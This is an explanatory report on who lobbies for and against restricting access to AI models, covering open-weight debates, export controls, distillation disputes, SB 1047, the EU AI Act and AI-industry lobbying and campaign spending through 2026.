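# Who lobbies to restrict access to AI models, why, and who benefits

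## What does it mean to restrict access to AI, and how do groups lobby over it?

An access restriction is a law, government order or developer's policy for its customers that limits who may obtain, use or copy an AI model. Two events in 2026 made access restrictions a political fight in the United States. In June, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models. In July, officials in Washington considered limits on Chinese models like Kimi K3 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and it came close to the best American systems. Since then, companies, trade groups, campaigners and officials have pressed for or against new restrictions, nearly all citing safety, national security or competition.

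### Model weights

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which are the simple computing units that make up the model. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone with a copy of the finished weights has most of what that money bought.

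The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests to it. An open-source model, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, also comes with its code, training data and documentation, under terms that let people use and change it for any purpose. Many open-weight models don't meet that standard, although politicians and companies often treat the two terms as the same.

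A closed developer can suspend accounts, and it can tighten a safeguard or fix a fault for every user at once. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model for download. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the model, which deters casual users, but people who saved a copy can keep running and sharing it. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on examples they choose, and so undo the earlier training that made it refuse harmful requests. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

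Supporters and opponents of restrictions agree that developers can't control a model's weights after releasing them. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter from technology companies against limits on open models, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The signatories and other supporters of open models see this as a benefit because a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, a researcher can study the model's inner workings, and no supplier can end their access.

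Much of the safety argument therefore depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. Bengio and colleagues caution that marginal risk is hard to estimate in advance, and that a series of releases can greatly increase the total risk even if each adds an acceptable amount.

### The kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Whom it binds |
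|---|---|---|
| Limits on publishing weights | A legislature or regulator | Developers that want to release open-weight models |
| Pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | A legislature or regulator; some developers also test by choice | Developers of models above a set level of capability, open or closed |
| Bans on government purchase | A legislature, or the executive for its own agencies | Public agencies and the firms that sell to them |
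| Trade blacklisting | The Commerce Department, through its Entity List of foreign organisations | Exporters, who need a licence to supply a listed organisation |
| Rules against distillation | Congress and the White House, through sanctions; developers, through contracts and technical blocks | Companies that train a model on another company's outputs |
| Nationality limits on use | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The developer of a closed model and, through it, foreign users |
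| Gated access | The developer, by its own choice | Everyone the developer has not approved |

Some of these restrictions are narrower than their names suggest. Putting a foreign company on the Entity List restricts what Americans may send it, but does not by itself forbid an American firm from downloading the company's published weights. A purchasing ban does not apply to private buyers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a mid-October newsletter article by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), reported that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and that purchasing bans and technical defences were being used instead.

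Restricting access by nationality can also cut off people the restriction doesn't cover. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans.

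A developer can gate access to its models without government involvement, for example by offering a model with strong hacking skills only to security firms it has vetted. Staged release is a similar approach in which a developer offers a model to progressively larger groups and watches for trouble at each step. Both work only while the developer keeps the model's weights private.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For example, a company could send a rival's model a million programming problems and train its own model on the answers, gaining part of the rival's skill at a fraction of the cost of developing it. Defense One (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model.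 The figures come from Anthropic, the alleged victim.

Congress and the White House responded quickly to the complaint. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would create a public list of entities responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions against them, and a White House memorandum on the same subject followed a day later. Rules against distillation are hard to draft because developers also routinely use it to improve and evaluate models, and nobody objects to that. Whether a case is illicit depends on how the company got the outputs, which outsiders can rarely see. Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that advocates of open models warn that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict open-weight models in general, including ones that their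 developers built independently.

### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Lobbying is trying to influence officials' decisions. It is legal, and the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Nearly every group with a stake in a rule lobbies, including charities and universities. Regulatory capture is an outcome in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Economists have a theory of why this should happen often.

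When a closed-model company successfully lobbies for mandatory testing, the result is not regulatory capture if the tests catch dangerous models at a price smaller developers can afford, even if the company gains from the law. It is capture if the tests catch little and cost so much that only the richest developers can pass them, because the law then protects those developers from competition at the public's expense. A record of the company's meetings and spending would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the rule and its effects. Capture can also happen without bad faith, since officials who depend on an industry for technical knowledge can come to share its outlook without anyone paying them. An industry can also profit at the public's expense by defeating a rule, so the same test applies to companies that lobby against restrictions.

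Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to capture. He has also attacked the idea of a federal testing agency, but for harm it would do whether or not any company stood to gain. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted in August, he wrote that such a "DMV for AI" would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China.

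### Channels of influence and the records they leave

Paid lobbying leaves the fullest record. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organisations with lobbyists on staff register with Congress. Each quarter they report how much they earned or spent, which bills and issues they worked on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, and who did the work. These reports can be used to track the industry's spending over time. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the Project On Government Oversight reported a spike in this spending in the third quarter of 2026. The filings need not state whether the client wanted a bill passed or killed, and they do not name the officials whom the lobbyists met.

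Private meetings may go undisclosed. The Act exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who holds only a few meetings does not have to register. The public knew about plans by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to meet lawmakers and the White House in the last week of July because Axios reported them. Letters to congressional committees can also stay private, since no general rule requires a committee to publish the letters it receives. OpenAI wrote to a House committee about DeepSeek in February, and Anthropic wrote to a Senate committee in June about the Chinese company Alibaba. Both letters reached the press. Freedom of information requests can reveal an agency's correspondence, usually months later, but Congress is exempt from them.

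Public comments are far more open. An agency that proposes a regulation normally invites comments and posts them online, with the sender's name and full argument. But Congress exempted export controls from the usual comment procedure, which leaves a large gap in the public record on AI access. The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List, or send a developer a licence requirement like the one of 12 June, without first consulting anyone outside government.

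An open letter shows who signed it and what they want, but it may not show who organised it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the July letter on open weights, while Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, says Nvidia put it together.

Candidates, parties and super PACs report their larger donors to the Federal Election Commission. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The reports cover gifts such as the $26 million that Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). Donors don't have to state what a gift is for. Nonprofit groups that spend on politics can generally withhold their donors' names, and a super PAC that takes money from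 such a group reports only the group.

Trade associations file lobbying reports in their own names and publish many of their positions. In December, for example, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Outsiders can usually find a list of an association's members but seldom learn which of them asked for a position or whether any objected.

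Companies also pay for research and employ researchers, and disclosure of these ties depends mainly on the customs of universities and journals. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every work in their bibliography that an AI company published or that has mostly company-affiliated authors. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article on the rules for open models, lists on its first page the outside roles of two of its three authors, both law professors, including a seat on a Microsoft committee for responsible AI. A think-tank paper may carry no such note. A funding tie is a reason to check the work more closely, but it doesn't establish whether the work is right.

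### Why "for or against open source" is too coarse

*Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), divides an AI system into eight components, including computing power, training data, weights, source code and human labour, each of which can be more or less open. A company can publish its weights and keep its training data secret, for example, so it is misleading to sort groups into supporters and opponents of open source.

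The same person can oppose one restriction in the table above and support another, which complicates a study of lobbying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July statement on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In the same statement he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and an end to sales of powerful chips to China. Masnick, who regards distillation as learning, not theft, replied that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good.

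Who is right depends a good deal on how a legislature drafts the rule. An open-weight developer can meet a duty that ends on the day of release, such as passing a test, although the test may have to be stricter because others can later remove the safeguards. A duty that continues after release can keep open-weight models off the market even if the rule doesn't mention them. Nobel and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. On their reading, it would have imposed monitoring and other post-release duties that no developer of an open-weight frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) could meet, because the developer can't update the copies in circulation or prevent their misuse.

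OpenAI is also hard to classify. It released open-weight models in August 2025, has warned lawmakers about distillation, and signed the July letter some days after it came out. Officials are divided along the same lines. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compared the models' spread through the American economy to that of equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. One of the report's findings is that the United States lacks an open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers want, and the first heading in its recommendations is "Build the American Alternative".

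## How did lobbying over open models develop from 2023 to 2025?

### Licences and a leaked model

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require licences for the most capable AI models. Senator John Kennedy had asked the witnesses what rules they would impose if they were in charge. According to the U.S. Senate's record of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, audits by independent experts, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself onto outside computers. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was slightly looser. In it, he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability.

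Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw that line. Altman said the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to base the line on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted startups, individual researchers and the open-source community to work under lighter rules below the line. He later told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't.

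The exemption therefore depended on a model's capabilities, so a sufficiently capable open-weight model would have needed the same licence as a closed one. This would have affected open developers little in 2023, when no open-weight model matched OpenAI's GPT-4, but the exemption would have covered fewer of their models as they caught up. OpenAI would also have been little affected at first, since Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had future systems in mind, not current models.

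The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted one, along with a safety review before any model was widely released, but he warned that heavy requirements could "keep out the little players". Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. Senator Josh Hawley, who thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, suggested letting people harmed by AI sue.

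Altman was asking for limits on releasing the kind of models that OpenAI already chose not to release. In his written testimony, he said OpenAI offered its strongest models only as a service so that it could watch for misuse, act on it, and protect its intellectual property.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, sent a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They acknowledged that open release lets outsiders find and fix flaws, and that keeping AI in a few companies' hands could entrench those companies. But they argued that Meta could not recall LLaMA, whereas a closed developer could respond to abuse. As an example, they wrote that ChatGPT refused to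 write a note for someone posing as a son who needs money, while LLaMA complied.

The senators asked Meta how it had vetted researchers, whether it had considered giving access through a programming interface, and whether it had a policy for withholding models above some level of capability or size. They did not ask the company to stop publishing models, but experts who spoke to VentureBeat considered the letter a threat to open-source AI. Meta went on to publish the weights of Llama 2 in July, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

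### The EU AI Act

The European Union already had a draft AI Act, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, large models that other firms adapt to many tasks. Hugging Face, GitHub, the research group EleutherAI and three other organisations replied with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked legislators to confirm that sharing AI components in a public repository would not by itself make a developer subject to the Act, and to set lighter duties for open foundation models. They counted several hundred openly available models that met the draft definition of a foundation model.

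They accepted that AI needed regulation and that openness alone would not make it safe, but argued that open models let outsiders study faults and let small firms compete. For example, a reporter traced the photo app Lensa's sexualised images of women to particular pictures in the training data of the model behind it. This is good evidence for publishing training data, which many open-weight developers keep secret, but weaker evidence for publishing weights alone.

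Mistral AI, a French company founded in April 2023, went further and opposed any regulation of foundation models. Willison quotes its chief executive, Arthur Mensch: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." Mensch compared a language model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people can use it to write malware. The German developer Aleph Alpha also wanted the law to cover only applications. A small firm building an application would then have to answer for faults in a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect.

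Both companies had unusual access to their governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, was France's digital minister until 2022 and said in office that "we need more regulation". In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. VentureBeat reported that he also told an interviewer the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form.

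In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint paper that backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*. Agence Europe reported that under the code, developers would publish technical data sheets giving the intended uses of their models and the results of bias studies.

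The three governments got part of what they wanted. Negotiators agreed in December on binding rules, but dropped most of the obligations that the Parliament had proposed. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the resulting text, under which every developer of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to firms that build on the model;
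- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A developer is exempt from the first two if it releases its model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category that the Act ties mainly to the computing power used in training. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in early 2024 that only GPT-4 was above the computing threshold. Legislators still required a training-data summary for open models because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains, an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data or about compliance with copyright.

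Corporate Europe Observatory describes this outcome as capture. Its count of meetings shows access rather than influence, for which it has better evidence. Stanislas Polu, founder of another French startup, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its new flagship model without publishing the weights. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while campaigning for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Legislators who had heard Mistral argue for a European alternative to American companies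 had not known about the talks, though the overlap alone doesn't show that Mistral was a front.

### The American consultation of 2024

President Biden had meanwhile ordered a study of open weights in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, conducted the study. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332, according to its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*.

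AI developers, trade associations, campaign groups and academics took part in the lobbying. The associations included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Software & Information Industry Association, which reported roughly 375 member companies in its *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024). Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, organised a letter to the Commerce Secretary defending open models. Meta also argued for open release. OpenAI saw value in both open and closed release, but wanted developers to test highly capable models for severe risks before publishing the weights.

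In July 2024, NTIA gave open developers a provisional win. Its fact sheet recommended that the government "actively monitor for potential risks" and refrain from restricting the weights of currently available systems (NTIA, 2024). NTIA had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds and act if the risks grew.

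### California's SB 1047

California's legislature was considering binding rules at the same time. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, backed by campaigners including the Center for AI Safety's political arm. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not require a licence, but it would have let the state attorney general sue developers that failed to meet these requirements.

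One of two provisions that particularly worried open-weight developers required a developer to be able to shut a model down. Early drafts did not clearly limit this duty to the developer's own copies. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty applied only to models and modified versions under the developer's control.

The other was responsibility for versions that someone else had modified. Under a later amendment, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using a large amount of computing power, would become responsible for the result. Below that level, the original developer's duty of care still extended to the modified version. This gave original developers limited relief, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. Nobel and colleagues judged the bill's post-release duties impossible for open-weight developers to meet, but a defender could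 answer that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. Developers had a reason not to publish because it was unclear how much care a court would expect from those who knew their safeguards could be removed.

Meta opposed the bill largely on this ground, arguing that it would deter companies from releasing open models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI startups, campaigned against it as a threat to startups and open-source developers. Google and OpenAI also opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should set rules for frontier models and that the bill could drive talent out of California. The letter did not directly contradict Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency, but OpenAI was now opposing a bill milder than the licensing system he had proposed.

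Anthropic shifted towards support. In July it offered to back the bill only with amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before harm occurred. Wiener adopted several of the company's suggestions in August. He also dropped a proposed new regulator and changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

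Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Meta had pressed a different objection.

### From export controls to the AI Action Plan

The Biden administration returned to model weights in its last week, when the Commerce Department issued an export rule known as the AI diffusion framework on 13 January 2025. The rule dealt mostly with advanced chips, but it also put weights under export control for the first time. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most countries if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt because the department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed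 models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a more capable model.

Days later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to the performance of OpenAI's best reasoning system of the time at a much lower price. The American debate had mostly been about what Meta and other Western developers should be free to publish, but it now expanded to include what Americans should be free to download.

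In March, companies responded to the new Trump administration's request for public comments on AI policy. OpenAI's response called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compared it to Huawei. In a passage on export policy, it proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese equipment, and Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". The proposal did not make clear whether this meant only DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, or also copies of R1 running on an American company's machines, which need not send data anywhere. OpenAI later told reporters that it did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek, and that it was proposing conditions for foreign data centres to get American chips.

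Anthropic asked the government to tighten chip controls and test both American and foreign models for national security risks. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also appealed to national security, arguing that open American models would help the United States compete with China. In 2024 they had argued for openness mainly on the grounds of innovation and competition between companies.

In May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the diffusion framework, including its control on closed weights, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Nvidia and other technology companies had campaigned against the framework's limits on chip sales, while Anthropic had defended the framework and asked for stricter limits.

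Altman returned to the Senate that same month. According to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025), he now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Tech Policy Press reported that when he was asked about having a federal standards agency set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." In his written testimony for OpenAI, he wrote, "We want to open source very capable models."

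The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government should create "a supportive environment for open models", partly by helping startups and academics get computing power. Officials argued that startups could build on open models without depending on a closed provider, and that the models had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards. The second argument applied only to American models. The plan also directed the Commerce Department to study how closely Chinese models' answers followed Communist Party talking points.

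## Who lobbies on access today, and with what money?

The organisations that lobbied on access in 2026 argued mostly about conditions, such as which tests a developer must pass before release and whether American companies may run Chinese models. Few publicly asked for a ban on all open-weight models.

The table gives each actor's standing request and its main channel. Several entries draw on the July letter led by NVIDIA and Microsoft, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

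| Actor | Standing request on access | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests for capable models, open and closed; action against large-scale distillation; tighter chip controls on China; no ban on open weights | Registered lobbying; a $20 million gift to a campaign group |
| OpenAI | No broad limits on open weights; action against distillation by Chinese companies | Registered lobbying; letters to Congress |
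| Google | No premature limits on open weights | Registered lobbying |
| Nvidia | No premature limits on open weights; looser chip export rules | Registered lobbying; open letters |
| Microsoft | No ban on open weights; more computing power for startups and researchers | Registered lobbying; open letters |
| Meta | Freedom to publish weights | Registered lobbying; its own super PACs |
| IBM | Rules for risky uses of AI instead of rules for models | Testimony; the AI Alliance, a coalition it founded with Meta |
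| Hugging Face | Lighter duties for open developers | Policy papers and public comments |
| Mozilla | No restrictions on publishing weights | Open letters and public comments |
| Linux Foundation | No premature limits on open weights | Research reports; open letters |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No bans; penalties for harmful use, but no liability for open developers when others misuse their models | Super PAC donations; registered lobbying |
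| Y Combinator, a startup investor | No premature limits on open weights | Open letters |
| Little Tech Association | No ban on open-weight models | Press and broadcast interviews |
| Business Software Alliance | Continued access to open weights; narrow safeguards for the riskiest frontier models | Letters to Congress |
| Safety campaign groups | Tests or licences for the most capable models, open or closed | Work on bills; public campaigns |
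| Security think tanks | Protection of closed weights from theft; chip controls; in some cases support for American open models | Reports and testimony |
| Academic researchers | Continued access to weights; public computing power | Public comments and open letters |

### How far the requests differ

Companies gave up little by signing the July letter, and the signatories don't all want the same thing. OpenAI signed it after proposing in 2025 that the United States and its allies ban some Chinese models. The letter's wording is compatible with that proposal, since the signatories oppose "sweeping restrictions" on distillation but accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying of closed models. Anthropic, which did not sign, could probably accept that wording too, so the disagreement is over which measures count as targeted.

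Anthropic did not sign the letter, but it does not oppose all open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests to find the dangerous ones. If an open-weight model failed such a test and its developer could not fix the problem in a way that users couldn't undo, the test would amount to a ban on that model.

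Andreessen Horowitz has a more detailed programme, which Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) set out in April in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They want legislators to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of open models alone. In most cases the company that brings a product to market would be liable for harm, and an open developer would not be liable for misuse by others. They also warn against "bans in disguise", such as a law that requires developers to revoke a user's licence, since nobody can revoke an open-source licence. They also want government agencies to consider open models on equal terms when buying AI.

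Punishing the user works when the authorities can find them. If an anonymous attacker abroad used a modified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might have nobody to sue.

Supporters and critics of open models sometimes use the same statistic in different forms. Ramaswamy and Perault write that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and conclude that the government should support American alternatives. In July, Senator Cotton's office warned the Commerce Secretary about security in a letter that cited an estimate that nearly 80% of all US startups build applications on Chinese models. The second version follows from the first only if nearly every startup builds with open-source tools.

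The Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes its executive director, Harry Godfrey, calling a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models from around the world. He was responding to officials who were considering limits on Chinese models. Startups would have had to pay to replace those models, but could have kept using American and European ones.

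The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, made its appeal to lawmakers on 2 December, a month after the midterm elections. According to Dille, it argued that open-weight models lower the cost of AI and that companies in many industries benefit. In July, BSA (2026) had also asked the Senate Commerce Committee for narrowly tailored safeguards on frontier models that pose national security risks, and for a single national standard that would override state laws. The two requests are compatible as long as open developers can meet the safeguards.

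Security think tanks are divided. RAND has urged developers to protect closed weights from thieves, including foreign intelligence services. In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a safe harbour for American open weights, which would legally protect developers who met set conditions. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, Tech Policy Press, 2026) argued that the United States should respond to the risks of open models by making it a national priority to develop safer ones.

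Academic researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside. They also need a fixed copy to repeat another team's experiment, since a closed developer can change or withdraw its model. Ramaswamy and Perault quote the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who called open-source development "vital to academia". Li runs a startup that Andreessen Horowitz has funded, but many researchers without such ties share her view.

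### Who pays for the advocacy groups

Philanthropists pay for much of the campaigning for stricter rules. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded the Center for AI Safety, AI research at RAND, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ramaswamy and Perault, who oppose the institute's views, write that it wanted onerous obligations on open models, which it called a "significant risk to society".

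Among these funders, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were also early investors in Anthropic. Critics can therefore connect Anthropic's shareholders to groups that want stricter rules. These ties don't show that Anthropic directs the groups, and the company was slower and more guarded in supporting California's SB 1047 than the Center for AI Safety's political arm was.

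Corporate money supports the organisations that defend open models. Mozilla earns most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser. The Linux Foundation depends heavily on fees and sponsorship from technology companies. Hugging Face is a company whose investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM. Google sells closed models as well as publishing open ones, so its payments to Mozilla don't fully explain why Mozilla defends open weights.

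The Linux Foundation also supplies evidence for the debate. Ramaswamy and Perault cite its finding that 78% of the business users it surveyed think open source improves security. The survey measured opinion rather than security, and Ramaswamy and Perault cite it when discussing open-source software in general, not model weights.

### Registered lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI spent little on lobbying until recently. The Washington Examiner reported in *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* that Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying. Its quarterly lobbying spending first reached $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

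| Company | First quarter of 2026 ($ million) | Second quarter of 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | about 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | about 1.2 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) gives most of the first-quarter figures and the totals for a year earlier, which were $360,000 for Anthropic and $560,000 for OpenAI. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

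Two of the first-quarter figures are estimates. Microsoft's is its half-year total of roughly $5 million minus its second-quarter spending. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, published by digi.no, gives that total, citing the Financial Times. Nvidia's is a quarter of the $4.9 million annual budget given in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, assuming even spending across the year, since Axios reported that the company had kept its spending steady from 2025.

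Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta again spent the most on lobbying of the large technology companies, $5.9 million in the third quarter, the latest for which companies have filed. According to the Project On Government Oversight, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier.

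That total isn't comparable with the figures in the table. The three companies' second-quarter figures in the table add up to $4.42 million, while the Project's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. The Project may have added outside lobbying firms' reported fees to the companies' own totals. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* says an organisation's own figure is meant to include those fees, so adding them would count some money twice. If the Project used the same method in each quarter, its growth rate is more useful than its total.

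AI is still a small part of federal lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counted almost $130 million in payments to lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, compared with $5.33 billion for all federal lobbying in LegiList's data. The AI total also covers much besides access to models. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year and pressed for copyright protection, according to Bloomberg Government.

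A company reports one lobbying total for the quarter and lists the issues without dividing the money among them, so none of these figures show how much anyone spent on access. In the second quarter, Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, among other subjects. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy.

Companies that lobby under the same issue label can also want opposite policies. Both Anthropic and Nvidia lobbied on export controls in early 2026, but Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia wants looser ones. The June order against two of its own models also gave Anthropic a reason to lobby against an export control. In the first quarter, the company had listed military procurement and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its technology.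 Anthropic therefore probably spent some of the increase in its lobbying budget defending its own business from the government, so the increase doesn't measure how hard it lobbied to restrict other developers.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Companies cannot legally give money to federal candidates, but they can fund super PACs. By July 2026 the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through them, according to Quartz.

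Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, received more than $140 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. In 2026 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $50 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist before the launch and advised Brockman on his political spending.

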